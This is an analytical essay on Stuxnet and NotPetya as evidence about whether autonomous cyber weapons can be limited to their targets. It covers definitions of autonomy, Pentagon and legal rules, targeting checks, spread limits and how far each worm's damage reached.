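# Stuxnet and NotPetya as evidence about autonomous cyber weapons

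## What makes a cyber weapon autonomous, and what makes it discriminate?

Stuxnet is a computer worm that sabotaged gas centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Security researchers discovered it in 2010. It infected more than 100,000 computers, but the only known physical damage was at that plant. Analysts widely attribute it to the United States and Israel, neither of which has officially acknowledged it. NotPetya is a worm that appeared in Ukraine in June 2017 and then destroyed data at companies in many other countries. The United States, Britain and several other governments attribute it to Russian military intelligence.

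Stuxnet and NotPetya are often cited in arguments over whether an attacker can confine a cyber weapon to its target once it runs without human control. Much of the disagreement is about what "autonomous" and "discriminate" mean, so both terms need careful definition.

A cyber weapon is software intended to damage, disrupt or degrade a target system. A worm is malware that copies itself from one computer to another without a person directing each step. The payload is the part of the malware that does the damage, rather than the part that gets it into the system. Stuxnet's payload acted on programmable logic controllers (PLCs), the small industrial computers that run machinery such as water valves, traffic lights and centrifuges.

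The controllers at Natanz were behind an air gap, meaning that their network was physically separated from the internet. Stuxnet crossed the gap on USB drives. After that, it operated without the attackers' control, as former Pentagon official Paul Scharre explains in *Army of None* (2018), his book on autonomous weapons. The attackers could not count on a connection to the controllers, so they had to build everything the sabotage required into the worm beforehand.

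### Four kinds of limit

People often ask whether a worm was "under control" as if that were a single property. At least four different things can limit a cyber weapon:

- Where it spreads. A spread limit is a built-in restriction on how far or how often the malware copies itself.
- What it damages. A targeting check is a test in the code that releases the payload only if the surroundings match the intended target.
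- When it stops. A kill date is a date after which the malware stops spreading or erases itself.
- Whether the attacker can recall it, meaning stop or change it after release.

A weapon can be tightly limited in where it spreads but not in where its payload runs, or the reverse. Stuxnet spread widely, but its targeting check kept the payload from running on almost all the machines it infected. Shamoon, which struck the Saudi oil company Aramco in 2012, did nearly the opposite. It spread over shared network drives, which kept it inside the company, and wiped the disks of the machines it infected.

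A worm can do harm just by spreading, even without a payload. The Internet Worm of 1988 did nothing except replicate. It reached perhaps a tenth of the 60,000 or so computers then online. Scharre notes that nothing stopped it from copying itself repeatedly onto the same machine, so it made many of the infected computers too slow to use.

Recall lets an attacker react to what a weapon does after release, whereas a kill date is fixed beforehand, when the attacker knows least about what the weapon will do. But recall needs a line of communication. The creators of Conficker, a worm that infected millions of computers from 2008, kept sending it updates and released as many as five variants. Defenders can also use such a line. When the FBI took down Coreflood, a network of hijacked computers, it redirected them to friendly servers, which sent a stop command. Stuxnet had some capacity for recall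 because its copies could pass updates to one another, but an air gap makes any such link unreliable.

### Three meanings of autonomy

The term "autonomous weapons" has no settled meaning, as Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) observed during a new American debate about it. Three definitions matter for cyber weapons, and whether Stuxnet and NotPetya count as autonomous depends on which one is used.

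The loosest definition of autonomy, common in legal writing on "autonomous cyber capabilities", requires only that software carry out its task without a person controlling it in real time. The software doesn't need artificial intelligence; a list of if-then instructions is enough. Stuxnet and NotPetya both meet this definition, as does the 1988 Morris worm, and much other malware meets it simply by replicating itself. Lawyers use such a broad definition because many rules of war require a judgment in the circumstances of the moment, and no one is present to make it when the software acts. But the definition is too broad to explain why Stuxnet damaged a single plant while NotPetya damaged companies across the world.

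A narrower definition depends on who selects the target. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous system engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The Congressional Research Service (2026) uses the usual shorthand, in which a human is "out of the loop" for autonomous systems, "in the loop" for semi-autonomous ones, and "on the loop" for systems that a person supervises and can halt.

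Scharre classes Stuxnet as semi-autonomous, comparing it to a homing munition, a missile or torpedo that senses its target and steers towards it. Most such weapons can't be called back after launch, but neither can an arrow, and in both cases a person has chosen the target. His analogy is an attack dog that police send after a suspect, as opposed to a wild dog roaming the streets. Of Stuxnet, he writes, "A human chooses the target and Stuxnet conducts the attack." In the same chapter he credits Stuxnet with "a tremendous amount of autonomy" and later calls that autonomy highly constrained. The two remarks are compatible because the worm did a long and complicated job without help but had almost no freedom to decide what the job was.

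The comparison between Stuxnet and a homing munition works well for the choice of target but less well for the search. By Scharre's own account, a homing munition can search only briefly and in a small area, so a crew fires it when they already know that a particular ship or aircraft is there. Copies of Stuxnet searched for months, across computers that nobody had listed. In that respect the worm looks more like the Harpy, an Israeli drone that searches a wide area for enemy radars and destroys one without human approval. Scharre counts the Harpy as fully autonomous.

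Stuxnet's target was described more narrowly than the Harpy's. The Harpy attacks enemy radars as a class, while Stuxnet's targeting check required a particular arrangement of industrial equipment. The directive's glossary makes a similar distinction, counting a particular formation of enemy tanks as a "specific target group" but not a particular model of tank. Stuxnet carried a description of its target rather than an address, but it counts as semi-autonomous because, as far as anyone knows, only one plant fitted that description. If the worm had reached a second plant with the same arrangement, the payload would presumably have run there too.

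NotPetya is harder to classify. No operator selected most of the computers it wrecked, which would make it autonomous on a literal reading of the directive. But the directive defines target selection as the identification of a target, and NotPetya had no targeting check to identify one, so it damaged whatever it could reach. On this second reading, it is more like an unguided bomb with a very large blast radius than like the Harpy, and calling it autonomous overstates what it could do.

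The strictest definitions require a system to choose its own actions as well as its targets. In *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2017), a paper for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, Kerstin Vignard argues that machine learning will separate autonomous weapons from automated ones, which carry out steps fixed in advance. Mike Walker, who ran the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest held by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA in which machines found and repaired software flaws, set a similar standard. He told Scharre that true autonomy in cyberspace means "systems that can create their own knowledge." Neither Stuxnet nor NotPetya comes close to meeting these definitions, because each followed instructions that people had written and could get new ones only from people.

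Scharre thinks the distinction between automated and autonomous lies mostly in the user's mind. In his view, people call a machine autonomous while its behaviour is mysterious to them, and automated once they understand it. This may partly explain why Stuxnet seems automated, since analysts have had years to study it. But Vignard's criterion largely avoids the objection, because whether a system learned its behaviour or a programmer specified it does not depend on the observer.

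### Why the Pentagon's directive leaves out cyber weapons

The U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 supplies the most widely used definitions in this field, but it does not cover cyber weapons. The January 2023 version excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities", and the original version, *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), excluded "cyberspace systems for cyberspace operations".

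The omission exempts cyber weapons from the directive's design requirements and senior review. Weapons that fall under the directive must complete their engagements within a time frame and geographic area that match the intentions of the commander and operator, or else break off or get further input from the operator. For a cyber weapon, that would come close to requiring a kill date, a spread limit and some form of recall. Autonomous systems also generally need approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three again before fielding. Semi-autonomous systems don't need this approval. Scharre reads Stuxnet as semi-autonomous, so on his reading a weapon like it would avoid the senior review even if the exemption were removed, though it would still have to meet the design requirements.

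Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 policy, says it left out cyber operations for bureaucratic reasons. Any new policy on autonomy was going to be hard to get through the Pentagon. Adding cyber operations would have made it much harder, and the drafters thought they would very likely end up with no policy at all. People familiar with the drafting also told Vignard that the exclusion was pragmatic, not a matter of principle. The two accounts may not be independent, but no other explanation is widely accepted. The exemption is therefore poor evidence that autonomy in cyberspace is harmless, or that it is different in kind from autonomy in a missile.

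Officials also had no shared unwritten policy to fill the gap. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, told Scharre that he would let a machine decide on a cyber counterattack in narrow defensive cases, though he acknowledged the risks. Bradford Tousley, who ran an office at DARPA, saw a role for autonomy only in defensive cyber operations.

The directive's wording may soon change. According to *Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 (NSPM-11) gave the secretary of defense 90 days to update the directive and required yearly reviews after that. A week later, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the secretary to warn against a hasty revision that would shorten testing or limit human judgment over the use of force. The 90 days ended in early September, but no updated text appears to be public, so the 2023 wording, including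 the exemption, is the latest available.

### When a weapon is discriminate

Specialists in computer security and cyber policy have set two technical conditions for a discriminate cyber weapon. The attacker must be able to direct it against explicitly designated targets, and when he does, it must minimise significant harm to anyone he did not designate.

Meeting either condition takes more than clever code. A targeting check is only as good as the attacker's knowledge of the target, and harm can spread to others through connections the attacker never mapped, as when a hospital turns out to depend on the same server as an army headquarters. The judgment also depends on what counts as "significant" harm. The security company Symantec described the extra computers that Stuxnet infected as "collateral damage", though the worm did nothing on them beyond hiding and copying itself. Anyone who counts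 an unwanted infection, and the work of removing it, as significant harm will judge Stuxnet more severely than someone who counts only broken machines and lost data.

The legal idea is similar. The Tallinn Manual 2.0, a non-binding 2017 study by a group of international lawyers, sets out how existing law applies to cyber operations. Its Rule 105 prohibits means and methods of cyber warfare that are indiscriminate by nature. A weapon is indiscriminate by nature if nobody can direct it at a specific military objective, or if nobody can limit its effects as the law of armed conflict requires. The rule therefore covers only weapons that no one could use properly, while separate rules on indiscriminate attacks cover the careless use of a weapon that can be aimed. Neither Rule 105 nor the two technical conditions require that a weapon can be recalled, so a worm that its makers cannot call back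 may still be discriminate, just as a missile may.

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions obliges a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The duty applies even in peacetime, but the state that wants the weapon conducts the review itself and need not publish the result. Russia is a party to the protocol. The United States and Israel are not, although the United States conducts legal reviews of weapons under its own rules. Diplomats have done little to adapt the duty to malware. Vignard found that Article 36 received particular attention in the UN talks on autonomous weapons but was absent from the separate UN talks on cyber security.

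A larger difficulty is that Rule 105 belongs to the law of armed conflict, which applies only during an armed conflict. Most cyber operations between states fall below that threshold. Iran was not openly at war with either of the suspected attackers when Stuxnet struck, and lawyers disagree about whether the damage at Natanz was itself enough to make the law of war apply. The case for applying it to NotPetya is stronger inside Ukraine, which had been fighting Russian-backed forces since 2014, than for the companies hit in countries at peace with Russia. Even for Ukraine, lawyers dispute whether wiping data without physically breaking anything amounts to an attack. An Article 36 review has the same problem, because it tests a weapon largely against wartime rules that may not apply when the state uses it. Other law still binds states in peacetime, including the ban on the use of force and the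 duty to respect sovereignty, but it contains no equivalent of Rule 105.

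## How did Stuxnet infect 100,000 computers and damage only one plant?

Stuxnet's makers needed the worm to pass through many computers they could not list in advance, so they limited its spread only loosely and relied on the targeting check to prevent damage to those computers.

### Crossing the air gap

Engineers program a PLC from an ordinary Windows computer, and the controller can then run by itself. In a technical analysis published in February 2011, Symantec traced much of the worm's design to the air gap around these programming computers. Because of the gap, every copy carried the whole attack, and the worm had to copy itself from machine to machine until someone carried it across on a USB drive.

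Copies on machines with internet access reported to the attackers' servers in Malaysia and Denmark and could download and run new code from them. Symantec, which began monitoring this traffic in July 2010, never saw the attackers send new code, and defenders soon redirected the servers' addresses. Copies inside a closed network could get updates only from a newer copy that someone had brought in. In practice, the attackers changed the weapon by releasing new versions in June 2009, March 2010 and April 2010.

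A person can carry malware across an air gap, so attackers don't always need a worm that spreads widely. Journalist Kim Zetter explains in *An Unprecedented Look at Stuxnet, the World's First Digital Weapon*, an extract from her book *Countdown to Zero Day* (2014), that an early version, Stuxnet 0.5, could spread only through the project files that engineers use to program Siemens controllers. *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2026), an article in Zetter's newsletter Zero Day, adds that a Dutch mole secretly installed Stuxnet on machines in Iran in the autumn of 2007. The June 2009 version could also spread on USB drives and across office networks. The attackers may have added these methods because they no longer had anyone who could take it all the way in, but the public evidence doesn't settle why.

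### The targeting check

Symantec's analysis shows how the 2009 and 2010 versions decided whether to release the payload:

1. The worm looked for Step 7, the Siemens software that engineers use to program the company's controllers. On a computer without it, the worm could only hide and copy itself.
2. If it found Step 7, it checked the model of the PLC connected to the computer. The working payload was for one model only.
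3. It then read the controller's configuration, which had to include at least 33 frequency converters from either of two makers, Fararo Paya in Tehran and Vacon in Finland. A frequency converter sets the speed of a motor by changing the frequency of the current that drives it. If the configuration matched, the worm wrote its own code to the controller.
4. That code waited until it had recorded about 13 days of the converters running at 807 to 1,210 hertz (Hz), many times the 50 or 60 Hz of mains electricity. Only then did the sabotage begin.

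The payload raised the frequency to 1,410 Hz for about 15 minutes and then let normal operation resume. About 27 days later it dropped the frequency to 2 Hz and brought it back up to 1,064 Hz over about 50 minutes. It kept alternating between the two attacks at similar intervals. Meanwhile the worm hid its code from anyone who inspected the controller.

*Stuxnet and the Future of Cyber War* (Farwell and Rohozinski, 2011) reports that Siemens acknowledged infections at 14 industrial plants inside and outside Iran. These infections tested Stuxnet's target check better than any number of infections on office computers, where the payload had nothing to act on. Natanz is still the only plant known to have suffered physical damage.

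But the check was less exact than some of its admirers suggest. The working payload required only the 33 converters, the right controller and the right speeds. Farwell and Rohozinski thought it could attack centrifuges at secret sites as well as known ones, which may have suited the attackers. George Lucas, a philosopher at the US Naval Academy, wrote that nobody had anything to fear from the worm unless they were running exactly 984 Siemens centrifuges. *Stuxnet and Its Hidden Lessons on the Ethics of Cyberweapons* (Singer, 2015) quotes him with approval. The number 984 matches six groups of 164 centrifuges, an arrangement that Symantec found in a second, unfinished payload that never ran.

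The worm's safety also depended partly on luck. Symantec found that its unfinished payload could accidentally change three bytes of data on a different model of Siemens controller if that controller happened to use the same label for one of its own data blocks. This might have disrupted a plant that had nothing to do with uranium, though no such case is known.

Even at Natanz, the damage is hard to measure. Zetter reports that the number of centrifuges enriching uranium fell by 328 between June and August 2009, and by 984 between June and November. Each cascade, or linked group of centrifuges, held 164 machines, so these falls equal exactly two and six cascades. That suggests technicians were taking whole cascades out of service, in which case the figures don't show how many machines broke. Zetter also says it is unknown whether the decline came from the new version of Stuxnet or from lingering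 effects of the earlier one, which had attacked valves. Lucian Constantin of PCWorld gives an estimate of up to 1,000 centrifuges destroyed.

### Why the limits on spread did not cap the total

The worm's best-known spread limit was that it deleted itself from a USB drive once that drive had infected three computers. An infected computer could still pass the worm to several drives, each of which could infect three more computers. A computer normally stopped infecting new drives after 21 days. Singer incorrectly describes the limit as three infections per computer, which would be much stricter.

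Limiting how many machines each drive can infect does little to hold down the total. Suppose that every infected machine infects one new drive and every drive infects three new machines. Starting from one machine, generation *n* adds 3ⁿ machines, so the total is (3ⁿ⁺¹ − 1)/2. The total is 88,573 after ten generations and 265,720 after eleven, so it passes 100,000 in the eleventh generation even though no drive exceeds its limit. This is only an illustration, since it leaves out the worm's spread over networks and assumes that every drive finds three uninfected machines.

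If each drive had been limited to infecting one machine, the same eleven generations would have produced only 12 infected machines. But the worm would have been much less likely to reach Natanz, since each drive would have had only one chance to carry it closer.

Stuxnet's kill date was 24 June 2012. After that day the worm would not install itself on a new computer or copy itself to a new drive. This stopped the spread, but only three years after the June 2009 release, which left time for eleven generations of about 100 days each.

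By 29 September 2010, Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, roughly 60% of them in Iran. The real total was probably higher, because the count included only machines that could connect to the attackers' servers.

### Did Stuxnet escape from Natanz?

A Belarusian security firm discovered Stuxnet in June 2010 while investigating computers in Iran that kept crashing and restarting. Journalists have given conflicting accounts of how the worm infected so many machines outside the plant.

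David Sanger of the New York Times, relying largely on unnamed officials, reported that a programming error let Stuxnet escape from Natanz. Dan Goodin of Ars Technica summarised this account in 2014, writing that the worm infected Natanz first and spread outside later, and that its American and Israeli makers had never intended it to escape.

In Zetter's account, the worm instead travelled into Natanz from outside. The attackers first infected companies that probably had links to Natanz as contractors, hoping that employees would unwittingly carry the worm in on flash drives. She names four companies, and the Russian security firm Kaspersky named a fifth, Kala Electric. The worm hit the first, Foolad Technic, on 23 June 2009, 12 hours after the attackers finished building that version. A month later, an engineer at another of the companies, Neda, complained on a Siemens forum that every PC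 at his firm had the same fault in a Step 7 file. He suspected a virus was spreading on flash drives, but scans found nothing.

The best evidence for Zetter's account is the log that each copy of Stuxnet carried of the computers it had passed through. Symantec collected 3,280 copies and traced 12,000 infections back to ten initial infections at five organisations. *Stuxnet infected Natanz plant via carefully selected targets* (Grooten, 2014) reports that Symantec's Liam O'Murchu concluded from the logs that all the infections began outside Natanz. The traced infections are only about an eighth of the number Symantec counted, so the logs can't rule out a separate escape from the plant. But the logs explain the spread without one, and they are stronger evidence than recollections passed on by officials.

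Zetter's account still allows for mistakes. The Star Tribune quotes her blaming the worm's exposure on "flubs that should never have occurred". Grooten also reports Kaspersky's view that errors and design flaws let the worm spread from one of the five companies, Behpajooh, to many computers in Iran and abroad. Symantec's figures fit this view. The March 2010 version accounts for 69% of the traced infections, and the attackers released it at a single organisation, identified from the infection times as Behpajooh. Symantec warns, however, that its sample may be skewed.

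If Sanger is right, a skilled and cautious team lost control of its weapon through a bug, and others could easily do the same. Zetter's account implies that the attackers delivered the weapon by knowingly infecting bystanders' computers, so the wide spread was not in itself a failure of control. The logs support her account of the route. Stuxnet probably still spread more widely than the attackers wanted, since the spread led to the discovery of a secret operation.

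### A worm built to stay on one network

Research published in 2026 supports the idea that Stuxnet's wide spread was a choice. In April, the security company SentinelOne described fast16, a sabotage program from 2005 that tampers with engineering calculations. The Hacker News (2026) says fast16 predates Stuxnet by at least five years, counting from Stuxnet's discovery, but Zero Day argues that the two were contemporaries because Stuxnet's makers were already preparing it in 2005. The name fast16 appears in a leaked file from the US National Security Agency, and Zero Day says that the United States, Israel or another ally probably made the program. Iran is the likely target, though David Albright, a physicist who studies nuclear proliferation, does not rule out North Korea or Syria.

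Symantec's *Fast16* (2026) shows that this program had tight limits on both damage and spread. Its payload acted only on simulations of high-explosive detonations, and only once the simulated material passed a density of 30 grams per cubic centimetre. Uranium reaches that density only under the shock compression of an implosion bomb. The program copied itself from one computer to another so that every computer at a site would give the same false results. Before each copy, it checked that the new machine's address was on the local network, and Symantec concludes that its makers built it to stay on that network.

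Programmers in 2005 could therefore write a worm that stayed on one network. If the same governments made fast16 and Stuxnet, Stuxnet's makers knew how to confine it and chose not to, presumably because a worm that stayed on a contractor's network would never have reached Natanz. The comparison is limited because no one has established publicly how fast16 got into its target network or whether its restriction worked in practice.

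The discovery also suggests that the famous cases are a biased sample. Stuxnet spread widely and became public within about three years, whereas the public learned what fast16 did only after two decades. Worms that stay where their makers want them are less likely to be found, so the known cases probably make cyber weapons look harder to contain than they are.

### How much restraint did Stuxnet show?

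The specialists who set the two conditions for a discriminate cyber weapon count Stuxnet as a success because, in their view, it harmed only very specific targets and its spread did not itself disrupt the machines it passed through. They credit precise intelligence about the plant and software written to limit damage. Richard Clarke, a former White House counterterrorism official, told Smithsonian magazine in 2012 that the worm felt as if a team of Washington lawyers had written it or supervised the writing. Singer compares Stuxnet, which killed nobody, with a 1981 air raid in which Israel dropped sixteen 2,000-pound bombs on an Iraqi nuclear site and killed eleven people.

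Critics point to the infected computers that had nothing to do with Iran's nuclear programme. Their owners had to find and remove a program that let strangers run code on their machines. Kaspersky's *Stuxnet* says the worm did no visible damage to home and corporate PCs, but the computers that led to its discovery were crashing. The harm was small compared with that of a bombing raid, but it fell on people who had no part in the dispute.

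The attackers may have limited the damage to keep the operation secret rather than to protect bystanders. The specialists point out that the attackers wanted to break centrifuges gradually over a long period, and that damage elsewhere would have attracted investigators. An attacker who doesn't need secrecy would not have this reason to be careful. The design can't show whether lawyers or spies asked for the limits, because both would have wanted much the same ones. In March 2010, however, the attackers added a more effective way of spreading by USB drive, which made stray infections and discovery more likely. They seem to have put reaching the target ahead of restraint when the two conflicted.

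Another objection is that anyone who finds a copy of a released worm also gets its code. Private researchers took Stuxnet apart largely in their spare time, and other programmers later imitated some of its techniques in Irongate, malware aimed at industrial control systems. Aitel (2016), in *A Peer Review of the Latest Bellovin Paper on Cyber Weapons*, replied that nobody had built another Stuxnet from the original code. He also asked why anyone should worry about proliferation if such weapons require so much skill and knowledge of the target.

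How much other attackers could gain from Stuxnet depends on which part they reuse. The payload was of little use against any other kind of plant, while the spreading code could work almost anywhere. But much of the spreading code relied on flaws that outsiders already knew about. Criminals had exploited one of them in 2008, and a security magazine had published another in April 2009. Farwell and Rohozinski called Stuxnet a "Frankenstein patchwork" of existing methods. Its release therefore probably gave other attackers less than its critics feared. Aitel's broader doubts about reuse have held up poorly, however, because a year after he wrote, NotPetya spread with the help of an exploit stolen from the National Security Agency.

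Zetter mainly objects to the precedent Stuxnet set. In a passage Segal quotes in *Net Politics Book Review*, she calls it "a remarkable achievement" that was "also remarkably reckless". She thinks the United States made digital sabotage more legitimate even though it is the country most exposed to it. Ralph Langner, the German engineer who worked out much of what the payload was for, said Stuxnet could be a textbook example of a just-war approach but feared that it had opened Pandora's box. Lewis (2012), in *In Defense of Stuxnet*, doubts that it broke so sharply with the past, since armed forces had used cyber attacks since the 1990s. Even if Zetter and Langner are right, their worry would apply equally to a weapon that never spread beyond Natanz.

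Symantec estimated that making Stuxnet this precise took five to ten core developers about six months, plus many other people, and that they needed the plant's design documents and a working copy of its equipment to test on. Political scientist Jon Lindsay's *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013) concludes that the complexity of such weapons makes attack harder than people assume and slightly favours strong states over weak ones. Lucas Kello's *The Meaning of the Cyber Revolution* (2013) sees cyber weapons as a serious danger to strategic stability.

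Lindsay's argument is persuasive for weapons like Stuxnet but less reassuring about cruder ones. The expensive part was learning enough about Natanz to write the payload and its targeting check. An attacker willing to damage whatever the worm reaches doesn't need most of that knowledge.

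## Did NotPetya get out of control, or was it built without limits?

NotPetya had no targeting check, but its makers prepared carefully. They had a hidden way into Ukrainian companies for more than ten weeks before the worm appeared on 27 June 2017.

### How the attack worked

M.E.Doc is a Ukrainian accounting program that companies use to file their taxes. About 80% of the country's businesses had it, according to *The MeDoc Connection*, an investigation by Cisco's Talos security team, which examined M.E.Doc's servers within days of the attack.

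The attackers hid a backdoor, a means of remote access, in three official updates released on 14 April, 15 May and 22 June. It collected passwords and company details and could run any program the attackers sent. ESET's *Analysis of TeleBots’ cunning backdoor* (2017) describes the backdoor as a platform for both espionage and sabotage.

On 27 June the attackers used an administrator's stolen password to redirect the update server's traffic to their own machine, and sent out the worm. About three hours and twenty minutes later, they restored the server's settings. Talos saw no new organisations infected outside that period. The attackers could therefore stop distributing the worm through the server, but they had no known way to stop the copies already running, because Talos found no channel through which the worm could receive commands.

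Each copy searched for other computers on its network and could reach them in two main ways. It took passwords from the infected computer's memory and used them with ordinary Windows administration tools. It also carried exploits stolen from the US National Security Agency, chiefly one called EternalBlue, which worked on computers that lacked a recent Microsoft fix. One unpatched machine could expose a whole network of patched ones. Security researcher Roel Schouwenberg, writing in Vice's *NotPetya Ushered In a New Era of Malware*, thinks stolen passwords accounted for most of the spread and that the attack would have succeeded about as well without EternalBlue.

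The worm then encrypted the computer's files and overwrote the part of the disk that starts the machine. About an hour after infection, the computer restarted and showed a demand for $300 in bitcoin. Paying didn't help victims because the attackers had no means of restoring the data, and they collected only about $10,000. MITRE's *NotPetya* (2019) suggests that "wiper" is a better name for it than ransomware. The restart also stopped the computer from spreading the worm. Sophos' *NotPetya campaign* estimates that each machine spread it for only an hour or two, which was more than enough time on a fast company network.

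### How a worm confined to internal networks crossed borders

WannaCry, a ransomware worm that had used the same EternalBlue exploit a month earlier, searched the whole internet for victims, but NotPetya did not. Cisco Talos (2017) found no component in NotPetya for scanning outside the local network, and ESET found that it used EternalBlue only against internal addresses. This was a limit on its spread, similar to the one in fast16, and it seems to have worked as written.

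But a multinational company's internal network may connect an accounts office in Kyiv to every other office it has. ESET also traced infections abroad to VPNs (private encrypted links) between M.E.Doc's users and their foreign business partners. *Global cyberattack seems intent on havoc, not extortion* (Satter, Olsen and Bajak, 2017) reported trouble across Maersk's shipping business from Mobile, Alabama, to Mumbai, and cited Microsoft's count of at least 64 affected countries, including Russia.

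### What the damage came to

The usual estimate of NotPetya's cost is $10 billion. The Wikipedia article *Petya and NotPetya* traces it to a White House assessment that a former homeland security adviser later repeated. No detailed breakdown appears to be public. Two of the largest published company losses, about $870 million at the drug maker Merck and about $300 million at Maersk, add up to less than an eighth of the total. The White House spoke publicly only of "billions of dollars", and DFAT's *Australia attributes NotPetya malware to Russia* put the damage at hundreds of millions. The $10 billion figure is best treated as a rough order of magnitude.

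Sources also disagree about where most of the damage occurred. Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018) cites ESET's estimate that 80% of it was in Ukraine. *Limiting Viral Spread* (Kaminska, Broeders and Cristiano, 2021), a comparison of NotPetya and Stuxnet by three researchers at Leiden University, states that most of it was outside Ukraine. The two sources probably use different measures of damage. *NotPetya (2017)*, Minárik's entry in an online guide to cyber law, gives the 80% as a share of affected systems. It may well be that most of the affected computers were in Ukraine and that large foreign firms lost most of the money.

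The losses in Ukraine were not only financial. A comment on the ICC Forum, a website for legal debate about the International Criminal Court, cites reports that NotPetya hit a tenth of the country's computers, at least four hospitals in Kyiv, six power companies and more than twenty banks. Staff at the Chernobyl nuclear site had to monitor radiation by hand.

Counts of affected machines differ even for Maersk, the best-documented victim. Kaminska and colleagues give 49,000 laptops and 3,500 servers, whereas *NotPetya/ExPetr Cyberattack Case Study* gives 45,000 PCs and 4,000 servers. Both come to roughly 50,000 machines. The case study adds that only one copy of the directory that controls access to Maersk's network survived, in Ghana, and that staff retrieved it by plane. Without that luck, the loss would presumably have been larger.

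### Comparing the two worms stage by stage

Kaminska and colleagues argue that anyone who takes a captured worm apart can judge whether its designers tried to limit the harm. They compare Stuxnet and NotPetya at three stages.

| Stage | Stuxnet | NotPetya |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | A drive plugged in at Natanz; later, the computers of five contractors | An update to a program used throughout Ukraine |
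| Spread | Trusted networks, by way of several software flaws | Trusted networks, by way of stolen passwords and a leaked exploit |
| Impact | Payload runs only where it finds a specific configuration | Payload runs whatever the surroundings |

They infer from the entry stage that Stuxnet's makers meant it to enter one network and NotPetya's makers meant theirs to enter thousands. They infer from the spread and impact stages together that Stuxnet's makers probably wanted it to spread only inside Natanz, while NotPetya's makers wanted theirs on every system it could reach.

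This overstates how limited Stuxnet was at the first two stages, entry and spread. Its makers started it at five outside organisations, so they can't have meant it to enter only one network. The two worms' entry differed only in scale. They also spread in broadly similar ways, and NotPetya was arguably more confined because it didn't travel on USB drives.

Stuxnet and NotPetya differ at the impact stage because only Stuxnet had a targeting check. Kaminska and colleagues fault NotPetya for combining the ability to spread with a payload that could not tell one system from another. They accept that the ability to spread is not damning by itself.

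### What the company numbers show

The M.E.Doc backdoor also collected EDRPOU numbers, the identifiers Ukraine gives to every organisation doing business there. Kaminska and colleagues take this as a sign that the attackers intended the malware to spread widely and wanted to know exactly who was running the compromised program.

The inference is weak, because an attacker who means to hit everyone has little need to identify each victim. ESET, whose analysis Kaminska and colleagues cite, concluded from the same code that the numbers let the attackers identify each organisation and then choose tactics to suit it. That would be as useful for sparing some companies as for spying on others. The backdoor sent the numbers along with its requests for instructions, so the attackers could probably have withheld the worm from the Ukrainian offices of multinational firms.

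The attackers could not have confined the damage to Ukraine just by choosing the entry points. They could use the numbers to identify organisations that used M.E.Doc, but not to learn about the other computers on those networks. A worm released at a purely Ukrainian firm could still have followed a private link to a partner abroad. To prevent damage there, the worm would have needed to check its targets itself.

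NotPetya's programmers were clearly able to make it check the computer it was running on. Talos found that it looked for Kaspersky's antivirus program and, if the program was running, also wiped the first part of the disk. Such checks affected only how the worm destroyed data, not whether it did. A crude test of whether a computer was in Ukraine would have required far less knowledge than Stuxnet's makers needed about Natanz. The test would have made mistakes, but it would have spared many machines abroad.

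The attackers may have used the company numbers in a way outsiders can't see, because someone wiped the machine that had delivered the worm later that same evening. But no evidence has emerged that they spared anyone, and the victims included the Russian oil company Rosneft. NotPetya is therefore better evidence of what its makers chose to do than of what was technically possible.

### Accident, indifference or intent

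The limit on NotPetya's spread suggests that the wider damage was an accident. Minárik thinks the attackers kept the worm to internal networks "probably to make it more targeted", and that it then spread abroad through multinational firms. The damage in Russia also suggests a mistake. Robert M. Lee, who runs the security company Dragos, told Satter and colleagues that it was highly unusual for a state to show so little concern about collateral damage.

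An earlier attack may also have misled the attackers about how far NotPetya would spread. ESET attributes NotPetya to a group it calls TeleBots, better known as Sandworm. In May 2017 the group had sent another self-spreading program, XData, through the same backdoor, and the infections stayed mostly in Ukraine. ESET suspects that XData infected few computers because an M.E.Doc update, released a day before the attack, had removed the backdoor from most users' machines. If so, XData's limited spread was poor evidence of how NotPetya would behave.

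Schouwenberg doubts that the worm simply escaped. The attackers were skilled, knew Ukraine well and had been inside the accounting software for months, so in his view they would have known that foreign organisations were exposed. He sees no sign that they tried to protect them. ESET's history of the group supports his view of what the attackers knew. In early 2017 the group broke into a Ukrainian software company and used VPN tunnels, the kind of link that later carried NotPetya abroad, to reach the internal networks of several banks and other financial institutions.

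Some analysts go further and suspect that the foreign damage was part of the plan. Talos judged that the targets were Ukraine and organisations that chose to do business with it. Schouwenberg suggests the attack may have been a show of force or a kind of economic sanction on those companies. The security firm McAfee, cited in EuRepoC's *MACI NotPetya* (2023), saw it as a test of how victims would respond. Talos also points out that the attackers gave up access to most Ukrainian businesses in a single day, which suggests they wanted a very large effect. None of this explains why the attackers would want to hit Rosneft.

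The best explanation of the evidence is that the attackers were indifferent to harming foreign victims. They had good reason to expect such victims and took no known step to prevent the damage, though its extent may have surprised them. As Schouwenberg says, only inside access to Russian military intelligence could prove their motive.

The answer affects what the case shows about control. If NotPetya's spread was an accident, an experienced military team misjudged how far "internal" networks reach, and other careful attackers could make the same mistake. If its makers didn't care how far it spread, they made no serious attempt to contain it, so the case shows little about whether such an attempt would have worked.

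### Blame without a legal claim

On 15 February 2018 the White House blamed the Russian military for a "reckless and indiscriminate" attack, according to Government Executive's *White House Threatens ‘Consequences’ for 2017 Russian Cyberattack* (2018). Britain also blamed the Russian military that day, and said the malware's "indiscriminate design" had caused it to spread beyond Ukraine, according to Wired-Gov's *Russian military ‘almost certainly’ responsible for destructive 2017 cyber attack* (2018). Neither government accused Russia of aiming at Western companies. Russia denied involvement.

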